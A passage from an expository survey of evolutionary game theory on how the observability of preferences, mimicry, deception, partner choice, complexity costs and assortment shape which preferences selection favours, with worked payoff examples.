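When p is 0, an agent must treat everyone alike, so a secret handshake is impossible. Dekel and colleagues show that a stable outcome must then be a Nash equilibrium of the game in which payoffs are fitness. Otherwise some act would earn more against the current population, and a type that always performs this act could enter undetected. In a population of cooperators, for example, a born defector earns 10 as long as the others keep cooperating, and if its arrival makes them stop, cooperation collapses anyway.

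When preferences are never observed (p = 0), every strict Nash equilibrium is stable. If the incumbents always prefer to play their part of the equilibrium, entrants who do anything else lose fitness in nearly all their meetings, because nearly all their opponents are incumbents.

Two earlier results had pointed the same way. Ely and Yilankaya (1997), in *Nash Equilibrium and the Evolution of Preferences*, proved that selection on hidden preferences leads to aggregate play that is a Nash equilibrium of the fitness game. Aggregate play is the population's play as a whole, so if the equilibrium requires a player to choose between two acts with equal probability, half the population may always choose one and half the other. With weak extra assumptions, play must also be a perfect equilibrium, one that can survive a small chance of mistakes. The slow loss of conscience in the trust game at p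 = 0 was an effect of this kind, since a few trustors trusted by mistake.

Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001), in *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences*, model how preferences themselves evolve when a population divides into groups that play a game and fitter types multiply faster. If types are hidden and there are many groups, a preference for one's own material payoff is locally stable in almost any standard environment, and globally stable in a large set of them. The number of groups matters because an agent in a society with only one or two groups can get ahead by hurting its neighbours more than itself. If there are many groups, most of its competitors are in other groups and are unaffected.

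Under these results, hidden preferences can still be unselfish, because selection cannot remove a concern for others that is too weak to change what an agent does. Alger and Weibull conclude from the literature that evolution favours material self-interest only when preferences are private and the population is large and well mixed.

An agent whose preferences are hidden might still gain from commitment through something others can see. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) applies the indirect evolutionary approach here. In its baseline model, people's preferences are hidden and matching is random, but "moral AI" has commitment value because it is observable. How common the AI becomes depends on people adopting it, since it doesn't reproduce by itself, and people's preferences evolve at the same time.

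The results for hidden preferences also depend on the assumption that agents know how others will behave. *On the Evolution of Preferences* (Gamba, 2011) replaces this with the weaker assumption of self-confirming equilibrium, in which each agent does what is best given its beliefs and observes nothing that contradicts them. Those beliefs may still be wrong about situations that never arise.

Gamba's example is a short Centipede Game. Player 1 can stop at once, for payoffs of 1 to player 1 and 0 to player 2. If player 1 continues, player 2 can stop, for payoffs of 0 and 2. If player 2 also continues, player 1 ends the game with either 3 and 1 or 2 and 4. Altruists, who maximise the joint payoff, always continue and finish with 2 and 4. Selfish agents expect others to stop, so they stop at the first opportunity and never learn what would have happened if they had continued.

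If a share s of the population is altruistic and agents take each role half the time, altruists earn 3s on average and selfish agents earn ½ + s. Altruism therefore spreads once s exceeds one quarter, even though nobody can see anyone's preferences. This depends on selfish agents never experimenting, because a selfish agent who tried continuing among altruists would earn 3 as player 1 and 4 as player 2, for an average of 3.5 compared with the altruists' 3.

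### A small chance of being seen

Most real cases lie between the extremes, and Dekel and colleagues ask whether their results survive a slight change in p. The necessary conditions for stability survive for pure outcomes, in which everyone performs the same act. If p is close enough to 1, a stable pure outcome must still be efficient, because the handshake fails occasionally but works often enough for deviants to gain from it. If p is close enough to 0, a stable pure outcome must still be a Nash equilibrium, because agents seldom recognise a deviant type and so can seldom punish it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a born defector that incumbents punish whenever they recognise it earns 4p + 10(1 − p), more than the cooperators' 7 whenever p is below one half.

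The other result for hidden preferences, that every strict Nash equilibrium is stable, is much more delicate. Dekel and colleagues show this with a coordination game:

| | Other plays A | Other plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 6, 6 | 0, 5 |
| **B** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both playing A and both playing B are strict Nash equilibria. Suppose that everyone plays B and earns 2. Entrants of the indifferent type play A when they see another entrant, and B in every other case. Incumbents only ever meet B, so they have no reason to change, and entrants also earn 2 against them. When two entrants meet, there are four possibilities:

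| What happens | Probability | Entrant's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Both see** | p² | 6 |
| **Only the other sees** | p(1 − p) | 5 |
| **Only this one sees** | p(1 − p) | 0 |
| **Neither sees** | (1 − p)² | 2 |

Their average payoff is

6p² + 5p(1 − p) + 2(1 − p)² = 2 + p + 3p²

This is greater than 2 for every p above 0. Everyone playing B is therefore stable when preferences are completely hidden, but unstable if there is even a one-in-a-thousand chance of seeing them. At that probability, the entrants' advantage is only about 0.001 in the rare meetings between two entrants and zero in all other meetings. The theorem determines only the direction of change, so the change could take a very long time.

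By contrast, the outcome where everyone plays A is stable at every p. Incumbents who always prefer A earn 6 with each other. An entrant earns less than 6 whenever it plays B against them, and no pair of entrants can average more than 6.

Whether a small p is enough depends on the payoffs when only one of two entrants recognises the other. In this game, the one who plays A alone gets 0 and its partner gets 5. Their total of 5 is more than the 4 they would have got by both playing B, so even one-sided recognition helps entrants on average. In a Stag Hunt where two stag hunters earn 3 each, one-sided recognition hurts them, because the pair gets a total of 1 instead of the 2 they would have got by both hunting hares. The entrants' average is then 1 − p + 3p², which beats the incumbents' 1 only if p is above one third, so a population of hare hunters is safe below that level.

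Agents with fixed roles, such as buyers and sellers, need a separate analysis because entrants in one population play against members of another. Tu and Juang (2018) provide one in *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations*. At p = 1, a stable outcome must be Pareto-efficient, meaning that no change can make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. If p is slightly lower, a pure outcome need only be weakly efficient, so it can survive even if some change would benefit the buyers without hurting the sellers. It can survive because a handshake between a buyer and a seller must benefit both. If the handshake sometimes fails, sellers who gain nothing when it succeeds will lose by taking part.

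### Cooperation and conscience at intermediate p

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, universal cooperation is stable only at p = 1. The wary type that sustained it cooperates only if it is certain that its opponent will. If a few defectors enter when p is 0.99, an incumbent that cannot see its opponent's preferences faces a small risk of meeting a defector, so it strictly prefers to defect. An incumbent that can see that its opponent is another incumbent still doesn't know whether the opponent has seen its preferences. If not, the opponent will defect, so the first incumbent defects as well, and all cooperation ends.

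More tolerant incumbents, who strictly prefer to cooperate with anyone likely enough to cooperate, would not stop cooperating over a small risk of defection. But entrants can exploit them by defecting just rarely enough that the incumbents still prefer to cooperate. Agents who would cooperate even with a known defector are even easier to exploit. No set of preferences over outcomes prevents both the breakdown of cooperation and exploitation.

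Some of these problems are more serious in practice than others. If incumbents tolerate a 1 per cent risk of defection, an entrant who fully exploits this tolerance earns 7.03 instead of 7. Cooperation among such agents is unstable but may erode slowly.

Universal defection is not stable either. Entrants who cooperate only when they recognise each other average 4 + 3p when they meet each other, which is more than 4 for any positive p. So with these payoffs, neither pure outcome is stable at any p strictly between 0 and 1. Robson had reached a related conclusion about the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, where the handshake brings about the better outcome only temporarily.

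Conscience did better in the trust game than in the Prisoner's Dilemma. All trustees came to have a conscience when p was above one half, and half of them had one at any lower positive p. One reason is that a selfish trustor does best by trusting a trustee it knows to be honest, so visible honesty is rewarded even if trustors have no special preference for it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a selfish agent who recognises a cooperator does best by defecting.

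The survival of conscience at low p is also compatible with the rule that behaviour near p = 0 must be close to a Nash equilibrium. When p is below one half, trustors trust in a fraction 1.5p of all meetings, and both kinds of trustee earn 1 + 2p. At p = 0.1, trust occurs in 15 per cent of meetings and trustees earn 1.2. As p falls towards 0, behaviour approaches the equilibrium in which nobody trusts anyone. Half of the trustees still have a conscience, but they have few opportunities to act on it.

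The result that conscience takes over completely when p is above one half is less robust, because it depends on there being only two kinds of trustee. Suppose a third kind exploits 40 per cent of the time. A trustor who sees this still expects 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 from trusting and only 1 from refusing, so it trusts. The trustee earns 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4, more than the 2 that an honest trustee earns. If trustors follow their material interest and every preference can enter, a population of fully honest trustees is unstable at any p, even 1.

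### Mistaken signals

Players in the model of Dekel and colleagues often don't observe their opponent's preferences, but when they do, the observation is always correct. Oliver Pardo traced the fragility of strict equilibria to this assumption of perfect accuracy in *A Note on The Evolution of Preferences* (2015). The published version, *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* (2017), proves that if signals about the opponent's preferences are almost uninformative, all strict Nash equilibria are stable, however often players receive them.

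The coordination game shows how errors protect an inefficient equilibrium. Suppose that everyone plays B, and that a player receives a signal with probability p. With probability r the signal shows the opponent's true type, and otherwise it shows the type of a random member of the population. Entrants again play A when they seem to have met one another. Mistakes cost them 2 each time, because they play A against an incumbent's B. While entrants are rare, their overall advantage is approximately their share of the population multiplied by

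p(3r − 2 + 3pr²)

If r is below about 0.46, this is negative for every p, so the handshake fails no matter how frequent the signals are. If r is above two thirds, it is positive for every p above 0, as in the original model. Between these values, the handshake succeeds only if signals are frequent enough.

Entrants do even worse if they mistake incumbents for entrants at a fixed rate that doesn't shrink with their own numbers. If they always recognise each other but misread one incumbent in a thousand, they lose an average of 0.002 per meeting with incumbents and gain 4 per meeting with each other. They therefore die out unless they make up more than about one in 2,000 of the population. Rare players with a conscience faced the same obstacle in the trust game when trustors' signals were only 80 per cent reliable.

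Pardo's theorem and the example of Dekel and colleagues are both correct, and they show that p alone doesn't describe how observable agents are. Rare but infallible observations of preferences can destabilize an equilibrium that would survive frequent but vague ones. Since people's impressions of each other's motives are usually fallible, inefficient strict equilibria are probably more stable than the coordination game suggests.

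### Preferences about the opponent's type

Herold and Kuzmics challenge the efficiency result for p close to 1. Dekel and colleagues allow every preference over outcomes, but people also care who they are dealing with and why the other person acted. In one experiment that Herold and Kuzmics cite, workers responded differently to the same wage depending on whether the firm had intended a lower wage and luck had raised it, or had intended a higher wage and luck had lowered it. Herold and Kuzmics change the model only by letting a type's utility depend on the opponent's type. Almost any outcome can then be stable when p is close to 1.

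The limit is the minmax payoff, the most a player can guarantee itself however the other behaves. Herold and Kuzmics prove that every symmetric outcome that pays more than this is stable for high enough p. It is stable in a stronger sense than Dekel and colleagues require, because the incumbents earn strictly more than any small group of entrants. This takes only a single, fairly simple type, whose preferences make the chosen outcome the only symmetric equilibrium when it meets its own kind, and which tries to make the other's material payoff as low as possible when it meets anyone else.

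In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can guarantee itself 4 by defecting. In one possible population, members cooperate with each other 10 per cent of the time, earning 4.3 on average, and always defect against outsiders. At p = 1, entrants who use the secret handshake earn 7 with each other but at most 4 with incumbents. If entrants make up a share ε of the population, they average at most 4 + 3ε, while incumbents average at least 4.3 − 0.3ε. The entrants therefore fail unless they arrive as more than one eleventh of the population. Any higher rate of cooperation can be stable in the same way, but universal defection cannot, because each incumbent earns exactly 4 and incumbents cannot reduce outsiders' payoff below 4.

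Preferences that ignore the opponent's type are also vulnerable to drift. Suppose a population of visible cooperators slowly fills up with agents who treat everyone present as the cooperators do, but who would strongly prefer to help some type that doesn't yet exist. The newcomers earn the same as the others, so selection doesn't stop them. If that type then appears and defects, everyone still cooperates with it, and it earns 10 while the others earn about 7. Herold and Kuzmics show that this can happen in a broad class of games, including any in which the efficient outcome is not a Nash equilibrium.

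Hostility to outsiders also affects what counts as a fair test of a decision rule. Herold and Kuzmics's incumbents treat outsiders much as the demon in the case Greene excludes treats followers of one theory, but selection can put these incumbents in an agent's environment. If they are common, the agent faces many problems whose payoffs depend on what kind of agent it is.

Herold and Kuzmics extend their result to populations that play many different games, each with a fixed probability. Incumbents then need only earn more on average than the minmax payoff averaged over all the games, so in some games they may earn less than they could have guaranteed themselves. Selection here requires only good average performance under a given distribution of problems, which doesn't imply sensible behaviour in each problem.

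These conclusions hold only when p is high. When preferences are hidden or nearly so, incumbents can't punish outsiders they don't recognise, and a stable outcome must again be a Nash equilibrium. As p rises between these extremes, the range of stable outcomes widens gradually in some games and jumps at a particular p in others. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an incumbent only needs to know that its opponent is an outsider, not which type, because defection is the harshest response to every type.

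## Faked signals, chosen partners and the cost of complex preferences

In the models so far, the modeller decides how often agents see each other's preferences. In *Introduction to the Evolution of Preferences*, Samuelson (2001) objected that mimics could overturn the results. A mimic shows whatever sign others take for a commitment preference but lacks the preference, so it gets the benefit of seeming committed without the drawbacks of being committed.

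In the trust game, suppose trustees with a conscience have an honest face and trustors trust only people with that face. An exploiter with the same face earns 3, while an honest trustee earns 2, so these exploiters spread until trustors stop trusting the face. Conscience then slowly disappears, as it did when trustors never saw trustees' types.

Frank's model of honest and dishonest people avoided this outcome only because it left out such mimics. In 2011 Samuelson and Arthur Robson argued that the indirect evolutionary approach would remain incomplete until preferences, the signals of preferences and the reactions to those signals all evolved in the same model.

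### Commitment in people

Akdeniz and van Veelen accept that pretenders undermine commitment, and they expect an endless struggle between the committed, those who fake commitment and those trying to tell the two apart. They propose looking first at how people behave and leaving open the question of how commitment can be credible.

In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the split. Rejection leaves both with nothing, so a responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, but people often reject low ones. They do so less often when a computer generated the offer, or when the proposer's only alternative was an even less equal split. A fixed dislike of inequality wouldn't produce these differences, but a disposition that evolved to influence proposers might. In trust experiments, people return more money when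 the other player chose to send it than when they are simply given the same budget.

In an experiment by Tore Ellingsen and Magnus Johannesson, one player could keep 60 kronor or invest it. If they invested, the money became 100 kronor, and the second player proposed how to divide it. More people invested when the second player could make promises, and the second players kept their promises.

These results show that people act against their material interest in single encounters with strangers, but not that others can tell in advance who will, which is what Samuelson's objection is about. Two experiments that Akdeniz and van Veelen cite come closer to showing that. In one, people who saw only photographs taken beforehand did better than chance at guessing who had rejected an unfair offer. In the other, by Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher, proposers could see which offers a responder had accepted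 or rejected. Responders held out for more than they did when their record was hidden, so some were inflating their reputation. But responders with hidden records also rejected some positive offers, and pretending to be tough is worthwhile only if some people really are tough.

A signal that is right more often than chance may still not be reliable enough to favor conscience. If trustors in the trust game follow a signal that is right with probability r for both types, a trustee with a conscience earns 1 + r and an exploiter earns 1 + 2(1 − r), so conscience does better only if r is above two thirds. Akdeniz and van Veelen write that commitment need only bring better treatment some of the time, but the improvement still has to outweigh what the committed player gives up by keeping the commitment.

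### When deception evolves too

Heller and Mohlin (2019), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, let the ability to deceive evolve together with preferences. Each type in their model consists of a utility function and a cognitive level, a whole number starting at 1. Level 1 does not reduce fitness, and each higher level reduces it more. When agents of different levels meet, the one with the higher level deceives the other with some probability. The deceiver then sees the victim's preferences and can make the victim believe anything about what the deceiver will do. The victim does what is best by its own preferences, given the false belief. If the deception fails, or if both agents have the same level, they see each other's preferences perfectly and play a Nash equilibrium.

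In any game in which no two outcomes tie, a stable population must play efficiently in every match, even if the ability to deceive lowers fitness only slightly and deception always works on agents at lower cognitive levels. Playing efficiently here means choosing the pair of acts with the highest total payoff. The reason is again the secret handshake, which entrants can still use if they are as clever as the incumbents. Everyone in a stable population also has the lowest cognitive level. If all agents perform the same act whomever they meet, a higher level brings no benefit but still lowers fitness, so agents at the lowest level do better.

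Efficient play is necessary for stability but not sufficient, because a population of simple cooperators may tempt deceivers. Let k(n) be the cost of level n and q(n, 1) the probability that an agent of that level deceives one of level 1. The effective cost of deception is

c = min k(n) / q(n, 1), over all levels n ≥ 2

or the lowest price of one successful deception. Heller and Mohlin prove that the efficient outcome is stable exactly when the gain from deviating alone is no greater than c. The proof assumes that agents have some act that keeps an opponent below the efficient payoff, as defecting does in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

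With the payoffs used earlier, defecting against a cooperator earns 10 instead of 7, a gain of 3. Suppose that only level 2 is worth considering and that reaching it lowers an agent's payoff by 1. If a level-2 agent deceives level-1 agents a quarter of the time, it averages 7 + 0.25 × 3 − 1 = 6.75, less than the 7 a cooperator earns, so cooperation is stable. If it succeeds half the time, it averages 7.5 and cooperation breaks down. No other population is stable in that case either. Heller and Mohlin conjecture that such populations cycle endlessly between naive cooperation and periods in which several cognitive levels coexist and agents play inefficiently, but they don't prove it.

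Deceivers can persist in games with ties. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, where a win earns 1 and a loss −1, suppose that a player with a higher level of cleverness always tricks a lower-level player into losing. If the first four levels reduce fitness by 0, 0.8, 1.6 and 2.4, a population with 20 per cent at level 1, 60 per cent at level 2 and 20 per cent at level 3 is stable. Higher levels win more often, but the reductions cancel this advantage, and everyone's fitness is −0.8. It would be 0 if everyone were at level 1. When preferences depend on the opponent's type, as in Herold and Kuzmics's model, a stable population may also stay above the lowest level, despite the direct loss of fitness, because its members would otherwise be too easy to deceive.

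This answers part of Samuelson's objection. How often agents see each other's preferences now depends on which levels survive, and mimicry fails when the cleverness it requires lowers fitness too much. But the model excludes mimics no cleverer than their victims, because equals always see each other's preferences. Heller and Mohlin relax this assumption by letting undeceived agents see each other's preferences only with probability p. Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma then fails for every p below 1, as it did without deception. This holds however much the cleverness needed to deceive lowers fitness.

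### Choosing partners

Agents who can choose whom to deal with may avoid exploiters instead of deterring them. In *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, Wang and Wu (2026) assume that agents keep changing partners until no two of them would both prefer each other to the partners they have. Partners may toss a coin to decide who does what, provided each then wants to follow the result. Selection depends on the material payoffs that types earn once the matching has settled.

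Suppose first that everyone can see everyone else's preferences, and that two partners play a game with two acts, x and y. If both play y, each gets 3. If only one plays y, that player gets 8 and the partner gets 2, for a total of 10, the highest possible. An agent that cares only about its own payoff does better by playing y, whatever its partner does.

Two selfish agents paired together therefore always get 3 each. Both would gain on average by tossing a coin for the role that pays 8, but the loser would refuse to play x. Agents that care about the pair's total would accept the result, and two such agents average 5. Selfish preferences fail in any game where self-interest rules out the efficient outcome, including the Prisoner's Dilemma.

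Agents who care only about the total payoff have a different weakness. They are as content with 2 out of 10 as with 8, so they have no reason to leave a partner who always takes the larger share. If each pair divides 10, half the population is efficient agents and half is a type that takes 8 from them, and a fifth of each type are in mixed pairs, the efficient agents average 4.4 and the others average 5.6. Efficient preferences are safe only in games where efficient play always gives both partners the same payoff. Intermediate preferences don't solve the problem, because for any weight between 0 and 1 that an agent puts on its partner's payoff, a rival type does better in some game.

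Wang and Wu find two kinds of preference that do at least as well as any rival in every game of this class, whatever the rival's share of the population:

- A "morally constrained selfish" agent values its own payoff, but only when the pair's total is as high as possible. Otherwise it values the outcome at zero. If it gets less than half the total, it can leave with another of its kind and toss a coin for the better role.
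- A "parochial efficient" agent values the pair's total, but only when its partner is of its own type. Such agents seek each other out, so when one of them takes the smaller share, the larger share goes to its own type.

When preferences are hidden, only parochial efficient agents keep their advantage in general. Agents see labels, such as group membership, and know the mix of types with each label. A morally constrained selfish agent who invites others of its kind to form a new pair may attract a different type that spoils the agreement, so it may stay in a bad match. A parochial efficient agent gets nothing it values from other types anyway, so the risk of meeting one doesn't deter it from seeking a new partner. Wang and Wu show that agents then pair only with others who share their label, and that play is efficient under every label that may include parochial efficient agents.

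This makes observability partly a result of the model, because the information in the labels has to be consistent with whom agents choose. But the model assumes that everyone knows the true mix of types behind each label, so others take into account any impostor who keeps using one. It also describes only the matches that last. Wang and Wu suggest informally that agents reveal their types as they change partners and that labels become more precise, but they don't model that process. An agent willing to risk meeting impostors could lose a good deal of fitness before the process ended.

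### The cost of complexity

In most of these models, agents who see each other's preferences play an equilibrium of the game those preferences define. They leave out agents who ignore the other's preferences and always do the same thing. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, by DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, adds these fixed-act types to a class of games that includes the duopoly. Everyone knows in advance what a fixed-act type will do, and the other types respond by maximising their own payoff plus a multiple of the opponent's.

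Once fixed-act types are allowed, selection no longer singles out the spiteful preference in the duopoly. Without them, the stable multiple is −1/3, a moderate spite. Two firms with this preference each produce 11.25 and earn about 84.4, while two profit-maximisers earn 100 each. A firm that always produces 11.25 does equally well against the spiteful firms, so selection doesn't stop it from spreading. A population of firms that always produce 10, the ordinary equilibrium output, is also stable. Spite gains nothing against these firms because they don't cut output when a rival produces more. A firm with the imaginary subsidy of 3 from the earlier example would produce 11.5 against them and earn 97.75, less than the 100 it would earn by producing 10.

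Working out the best response to each opponent, as spiteful firms do, presumably takes more effort than always producing the same amount. If that effort lowers fitness even slightly, a firm that always produces 11.25 has higher fitness than the spiteful firms it imitates. But once most firms always produce 11.25, a firm that always produces 9.375 earns about 87.9 against them and does better than they do. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, when complexity lowers fitness, the only stable population is the one in which every firm always produces the ordinary equilibrium amount, here 10.

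The conclusion can reverse when agents play many games. A fixed-act type may need a separate act for each game, while an agent that maximises a utility function can use the same function in all of them. DiGiovanni and colleagues simulated populations of ten agents playing two games, with a penalty for each separate act or preference parameter and a much smaller penalty for optimising. When the penalty per act or parameter was high enough, the populations usually settled on a single weight for the other player's payoff, which was positive or negative depending on the mix of games. In one set of runs, one game had strong harmful effects on the other player and the second had weak helpful effects. Spite, a negative weight, evolved even when the harmful game made up only a small share of play.

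These simulations show that penalising complexity can favour concern for others, but not that it usually does. DiGiovanni and colleagues raised the penalty for each parameter until the populations almost always settled on utility maximisers. In the main runs, this penalty was 100 or 200 times the penalty for optimising. They acknowledge that this may look unrealistic, but argue that learning a rule for each situation takes continuing effort, while the effort of becoming an optimiser is mostly made once.

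Complexity costs also weaken the secret handshake, because it is more complicated than a fixed act. In the earlier coordination game, entrants who always recognised one another gained 4 in each meeting among themselves and nothing elsewhere. If the handshake lowered their payoff by 0.01 in every meeting, they would spread only if they started as more than one in 400 of the population. An inefficient population could therefore last even if all preferences were visible. The same objection applies to Heller and Mohlin's efficiency result, because their model penalises higher cognitive levels but not complicated preferences.

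None of this answers Samuelson, because DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that agents know each other's utility functions. They acknowledge that agents often have reasons to misrepresent their own.

### Rewarding and punishing in small groups

Commitment can work even when nobody knows any individual's type. In the model in *Carrot or Stick?* (Herold 2003), a large population splits randomly into groups. Agents meet in anonymous pairs within their group, then the groups dissolve and form again. Agents don't know their partner's type, but they know how many agents of each type are in their group. One agent can therefore change how the whole group behaves, which it could not do in a single large population.

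In Herold's main example, each group has 20 first movers and 20 second movers. A first mover gets 1 if it defects, 2 if it cooperates and its partner rewards it, and 0 if it cooperates and gets no reward. It therefore cooperates only if more than half of the group's second movers are rewarders. A second mover gets 0 if its partner defects and 5 if its partner cooperates, minus 1 if it rewards that cooperation.

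An agent gains from being a rewarder when exactly 10 of the other 19 second movers are rewarders too. As the eleventh, it brings about cooperation and gets 4 instead of 0. If 11 or more of the others are rewarders, the group would have cooperated anyway, and the agent loses 1 by rewarding. The expected gain and loss are equal when about 59 per cent of the population are rewarders. At that share, a rewarder brings about cooperation 15.6 per cent of the time and gives an unnecessary reward 62.6 per cent of the time. Rewarders spread when their share is lower than this, and selfish agents spread when it is higher.

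Suppose instead that a second mover can give up 1 to take 2 from a partner who defects. Unlike rewarders, these punishers do badly while they are rare, because they punish constantly without changing how first movers behave. Once they are common, first movers cooperate and punishers almost never have to act. With the other payoffs unchanged, punishers take over if they start above about 44 per cent of the population and die out if they start below it. If both kinds can evolve, rewarders can enter a selfish population and reach 59 per cent, by which time there is enough cooperation for punishers to do well and replace everyone else. The cooperation punishers enforce isn't always efficient, because fear of punishment can make first movers give up more than their partners gain.

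Group size matters a great deal. If rewarders are 1 per cent of the population in the example, their advantage is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per meeting, so any disadvantage of being a rewarder would outweigh it. With four second movers in each group, the advantage is about 0.001 and rewarders settle at 92 per cent. Herold proves that larger groups support a smaller share of rewarders if the fraction needed for cooperation stays the same.

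Herold makes a weaker assumption, that agents know about the group but not about each individual in it. Herold's example is newspaper boxes that rely on honesty, where counting the money shows roughly how many people paid but not which ones. Mimicry can return here too, because if first movers have to judge the group from its past behaviour, a selfish second mover may give rewards to protect the group's reputation. Herold replies that agents who care little about the future wouldn't do this, and that the small effort of thinking would discourage such a complicated strategy.

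### How much observability is explained

Heller and Mohlin derive how often deception succeeds in a stable population. In their model with hidden types, Wang and Wu derive how agents sort themselves by label. Both explain part of what agents can see, but Heller and Mohlin still assume that equally clever agents read each other perfectly, and Wang and Wu still assume that everyone knows what each label means. Herold assumes that agents know the group's make-up, but not that they know about individuals. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume full observability, as Wang and Wu do in their basic model. The experiments that Akdeniz and van Veelen review suggest that people can detect commitment to some extent, but don't explain why mimics haven't destroyed this ability.

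## Selection when like meets like

Cooperation can spread even if no one recognises anyone else's type, as long as cooperators tend to meet other cooperators. In most of the models so far, agents met at random, and selection on hidden preferences then favoured behaviour that served an agent's material interest. But people often deal with relatives, neighbours and former classmates, who are more likely than strangers to have inherited or learned the same type. Biologists call the tendency to meet one's own type assortment. Mimics can't exploit it by faking a signal, because it doesn't depend on signals.

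### Fitness as a conditional average

The philosopher Brian Skyrms (1994), in *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision*, showed that assortment changes how one has to calculate fitness. When agents meet at random, the fitness of strategy B is its average payoff over the whole population:

W(B) = Σᵢ Pr(Aᵢ) · π(B, Aᵢ)

Here Pr(Aᵢ) is the share of the population that plays strategy Aᵢ. If pairing isn't random, these are the wrong weights, because agents with different strategies meet different opponents. The right weight is the probability of meeting Aᵢ given that one plays B:

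W(B) = Σᵢ Pr(Aᵢ | B) · π(B, Aᵢ)

This has the same form as expected utility in *The Logic of Decision*, where the philosopher Richard Jeffrey set out what is now called evidential decision theory.

Skyrms's example is a Prisoner's Dilemma with these payoffs to the row player:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 0.9 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 1 | 0.6 |

Suppose that half the population cooperates. If agents meet at random, cooperators average 0.45 and defectors 0.8. If each agent instead has a 0.9 chance of meeting another of its own kind, cooperators average 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and defectors average 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.64. Cooperation now spreads, even though defection earns more against any given opponent. Skyrms also proves that under perfect correlation, where each strategy meets only itself, selection must favour the strategy that earns the most against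 itself.

The formula also affects the score V(d) used to compare decision rules. With random matching, every rule meets the same mix of opponents, so one problem distribution P applies to all of them. With assortment, each rule has its own distribution, P(i | d). In the example, 90% of cooperators' partners are cooperators, compared with 10% of defectors' partners. Ranking the rules therefore requires knowing how often each rule meets each problem, not just how often each problem occurs in the environment.

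These conditional probabilities depend on how common each type is. Every mixed pair contains one cooperator and one defector, so the number of cooperators who meet defectors equals the number of defectors who meet cooperators. Both types can therefore meet their own kind 90 per cent of the time only while they are equally common. Working out what happens as one type spreads requires a rule for how the probabilities change.

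### How much assortment cooperation needs

In the simplest rule, an agent meets its own type with probability σ and otherwise meets a random member of the population. If x is the share of cooperators, then

- a cooperator meets a cooperator with probability σ + (1 − σ)x, and
- a defector meets a cooperator with probability (1 − σ)x.

The difference between the two is always σ. In Skyrms's example it is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

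The following calculation extends that example to any fixed σ. Cooperators' fitness is 0.9[σ + (1 − σ)x] and defectors' fitness is 0.6 + 0.4(1 − σ)x, so cooperators do better when

0.9σ − 0.6 + 0.5(1 − σ)x > 0

When cooperators are very rare, x is close to 0 and the condition becomes σ > 2/3, which they must meet to invade a population of defectors. When nearly everyone cooperates, x is close to 1 and the condition becomes σ > 1/4, which is enough for cooperators to resist defectors.

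Between these values, universal cooperation and universal defection are both stable, and which one the population reaches depends on the initial share of cooperators. Cooperation spreads if that share is above 80 per cent when σ is 0.4, 60 per cent when σ is 0.5, and 30 per cent when σ is 0.6.

Assortment may also change as a population changes. In Skyrms's model of detection, cooperation spreads only if cooperators make up more than 75 per cent of the population. Two rounds of meetings are enough to produce this threshold. Suppose everyone first meets a random partner, and cooperators who meet each other recognise this and play. The rest then meet a second random partner from among themselves, whom they must accept. If x is the proportion of cooperators in the population, a cooperator ends up with another cooperator with probability 2x/(1 + x), and a defector ends up with a cooperator with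 probability x/(1 + x). Cooperators' fitness is then 1.8x/(1 + x) and defectors' is (0.6 + x)/(1 + x), and the two are equal at x = 0.75.

The difference between the two probabilities, x/(1 + x), serves as σ here. It is one half when nearly everyone cooperates, which is enough to keep defectors out, but it falls toward zero as cooperators become rare, because a rare cooperator usually meets defectors in both rounds. Even perfect recognition doesn't help cooperation get started in this model, because a cooperator can turn down only one partner.

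### Ratifiability in a population

When pairing isn't random, Maynard Smith and Price's definition of an evolutionarily stable strategy no longer applies. Skyrms replaces it with a variant of ratifiability, a test that Jeffrey had added to evidential decision theory. An act is ratifiable if it still looks best given that one is about to choose it. In the population version, a strategy passes if it still has above-average fitness under the pairing probabilities that would hold if nearly everyone used it. When σ is between one quarter and two thirds, cooperation and defection both pass.

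Cooperation usually fails the test for an individual. Suppose an agent has decided to cooperate and takes this as evidence that its partner will cooperate with probability 0.9. If that probability stays the same whatever the agent now does, cooperating is worth 0.81 and defecting is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96. In a population, however, defectors meet other defectors more often than cooperators do. If nearly everyone cooperates and σ is one half, a rare defector meets another defector half the time and averages 0.8, while cooperators earn 0.9.

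### Hamilton's rule

The biologist William Hamilton gave the best-known condition for the spread of altruism in 1964. It applies when cooperating has the same cost c to the agent, and gives the same benefit b to the partner, whatever the partner does. The Prisoner's Dilemma from the beginning, with payoffs of 7, 1, 10 and 4, is such a game. Two defectors earn 4 each, and an agent that cooperates gives up 3 and adds 6 to its partner's payoff. Let R be the probability that a cooperator meets a cooperator minus the probability that a defector does. Cooperators then receive the benefit more often than defectors by R, so cooperation spreads if

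R · b > c

With these payoffs, selection favours cooperation only when R exceeds one half, whatever the share of cooperators. The same threshold applies to an EDT agent facing a near-copy. The agent cooperated when the similarity was above 75 per cent. At exactly 75 per cent, the probability that the copy cooperates is 0.75 if the agent cooperates and 0.25 if it defects, a difference of one half.

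Skyrms's own dilemma has two thresholds because the payoff an agent loses by cooperating depends on what its partner does. Cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by only 0.1 if its partner cooperates, but by 0.6 if its partner defects.

Biologists often explain Hamilton's rule by saying that an agent should count its relatives' offspring as well as its own. Hamilton himself suggested a shortcut in 1971, which was to multiply the partner's payoff by the pair's relatedness and add the result to the agent's own payoff. Skyrms (2002), in *Altruism, Inclusive Fitness, and “The Logic of Decision”*, shows where this shortcut goes wrong, though it gives the right answer in Hamilton's example. In that example, two siblings earn 3 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect, while a lone defector earns 4 and a lone cooperator 1. Adding half the partner's payoff makes cooperating and defecting equally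 good.

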